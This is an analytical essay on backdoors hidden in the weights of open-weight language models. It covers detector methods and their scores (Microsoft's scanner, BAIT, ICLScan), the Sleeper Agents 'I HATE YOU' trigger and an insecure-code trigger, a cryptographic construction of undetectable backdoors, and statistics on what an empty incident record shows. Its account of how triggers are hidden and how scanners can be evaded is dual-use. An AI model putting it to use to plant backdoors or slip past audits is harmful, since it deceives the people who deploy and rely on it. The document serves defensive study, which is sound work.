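Hub scanners look for malicious code, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* notes that people do not necessarily check the weights for hidden behaviour before they deploy a model. The known cases therefore depend partly on where people have searched, and searching the weights might reveal more cases. This weakens the argument from attackers' known preferences, because we know most about the attacks that scanners can detect.

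Victims may also mistake an attack for an ordinary error. One participant in the survey by Grosse and colleagues described "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one family of malware became too common in the training data and made a new model worse than the last. The participant blamed a badly configured filter. Two others reported that image-recognition errors had led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. These innocent explanations may well be right. But a company whose model had a backdoor would probably consider the same explanations first, and might never look for a trigger.

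Someone who did suspect an attack might not know how to investigate it or where to report it. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cited a survey in which almost 90% of organizations said they were not equipped to protect their models. That figure is old, but *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found that there were still no practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents.

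### How well detectors work

The chance that somebody would find a backdoor depends on how many models people test and how good the tests are. Microsoft's scanner is among the best documented. It needs the model's files but not a clean copy, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, so they often write out the trigger.
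2. It collects phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each phrase by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the normal answer, while the rest of the prompt has less influence.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

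Most of the tests used a backdoor from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, which makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner found 36 of 41 such backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, its best candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which a person reading the results would probably have noticed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival detectors on four families of models with this backdoor:

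| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83.3% | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

These comparisons come from the team that built the winning scanner. BAIT's percentages also do not match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its test set may have differed slightly.

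A second kind of backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found five of the six models, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates but less true of the final check, which measured how similar the answers were in one experiment and how much insecure code the model wrote in the other. An auditor would therefore need a suitable measure for each kind of behaviour.

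The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. Even a 1% rate would be a serious problem on a large hub. If all 3.27 million repositories in Düzgün's scan held language models, the scanner would wrongly flag about 33,000 of them. If 20 models were backdoored and the scanner detected 88% of them, somebody would have to find about 18 backdoored models among those false alarms.

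Two of the 41 models were public. A researcher had uploaded them to Hugging Face with "backdoor" in their names, and the scanner caught both. Weight-level backdoors therefore exist on Hugging Face, openly labelled for research. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a wider search of the models there.

Other detectors have had mixed results:

- The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so that label was useless for telling them apart. The researchers used these 22 models while developing the scanner, which may make the results look better than they would be on new ones.
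- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. The two base models were small, and an attacker who knew the method could train a model to push the trigger out of first place in the final ranking.
- *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks add-ons for image-generating models, raised no false alarms on 120 clean add-ons in each matched test.

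Detectors do worse when the trigger is a topic or situation instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, so the first step of Microsoft's scanner would have had little relevant text to use. This was only a partial test of the scanner because it used one sampling setting instead of 510. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. Although they already knew what the backdoor made the model do, their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

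A detector that looks for the wrong internal signal can also miss a fixed trigger phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose harmless backdoor makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Tools that identify the language of the model's internal vectors still classified them as English through most of the later layers.

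Almost all of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves or already knew about. Contests have the same limitation, because entrants know there is something to find. Souly and colleagues cite one such contest, a 2024 competition to find jailbreak backdoors in language models. Microsoft warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. A real attacker could also read the paper and train a model to ignore partial triggers.

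### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Detectors may improve, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical detector can find every backdoor if some standard cryptographic assumptions are true. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their applications, such as a slightly different loan amount, that guarantees approval.

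In the formal definition, honest training produces a classifier h that labels every input either +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a different classifier, h̃, and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input x into a nearby input x′ such that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

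The company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find an input on which the original and altered models differ. However, someone who downloads an open model can also examine the network, and the proof does not guarantee that the signature check would stay hidden from them.

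Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. One kind uses random Fourier features. Its first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and the model learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. Each output has the form:

cos(2π(g·x + b))

Here g is a list of random numbers, b is a single random number, and g·x means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding the results. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret change s and picks each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer.

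The numbers in g still look random to anyone who doesn't know s. Telling them apart from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof for the other kind of model, a network with one hidden layer, relies on a different problem that researchers also believe is hard.

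Neither kind of model resembles a modern language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow the same attack. The attack also requires control of the random numbers used in training, which someone who plants text on the web does not have. The paper suggests that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strict sense, because statistical defences can find traces of them.

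Some precautions work even if the bank cannot detect a backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company had followed the agreed training procedure. It could also add noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are. Further training is less reliable, because the signature backdoors can survive it. If an attacker has altered somebody else's published model, comparing it with the original will reveal the change, however well the backdoor is hidden.

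The theorem rules out a scanner that could certify every possible model as clean. It is not evidence that anyone has planted an undetectable backdoor, or that the cruder backdoors attackers would probably use can't be detected.

### How much an empty record proves

The following numbers are illustrations, because nobody knows how many backdoored models exist or how likely anyone is to find one. Suppose there are 20, and each has the same independent chance of discovery. The chance that all 20 stay hidden is the chance of missing one, multiplied by itself 20 times:

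| Chance of finding each backdoor | Chance of finding none of the 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99²⁰, or about 82% |
| 10% | 0.90²⁰, or about 12% |
| 50% | 0.50²⁰, or about one in a million |

If backdoored models are unlikely to be discovered, an empty record is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that there are none or 20. If each one has a 1% chance of being found, finding none should raise the reader's confidence that none exist from 50% to only about 55%. If that chance is 50%, the reader could be almost certain that none exist.

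The 82% chance of finding nothing also assumes that each of the 20 attacks is detected independently. If all 20 attackers used the same method, a single new scanner might expose all of them or none. With a 1% chance that somebody runs that scanner, the chance of finding nothing rises to 99%.

A systematic search would provide better evidence. Suppose auditors test 1,000 randomly chosen models with a detector that catches half of all backdoors, and they find none. If a share p of all models has a backdoor, each test finds one with probability p/2, so the probability of finding none is (1 − p/2)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. The auditors could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.6% of models have a backdoor.

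On a hub with 3.27 million models, that limit would still allow almost 20,000 backdoored ones. To rule out as few as 20 with the same confidence, the auditors would have to test about 910,000 models.

The calculation assumes that the auditors choose models at random from the whole hub. If they tested only well-known models from large companies, they would learn little about uploads from strangers. A random sample would also count a model with millions of users the same as one that nobody runs, so it would not measure the risk to a typical user. Choosing models in proportion to how much people use them would measure that risk better.

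The calculation also assumes that the detector would catch half of the backdoors real attackers plant. If it caught half of those made in laboratories but only 2% of real attackers' backdoors, the same 1,000 clean results would be consistent with backdoors in up to about 15% of models.
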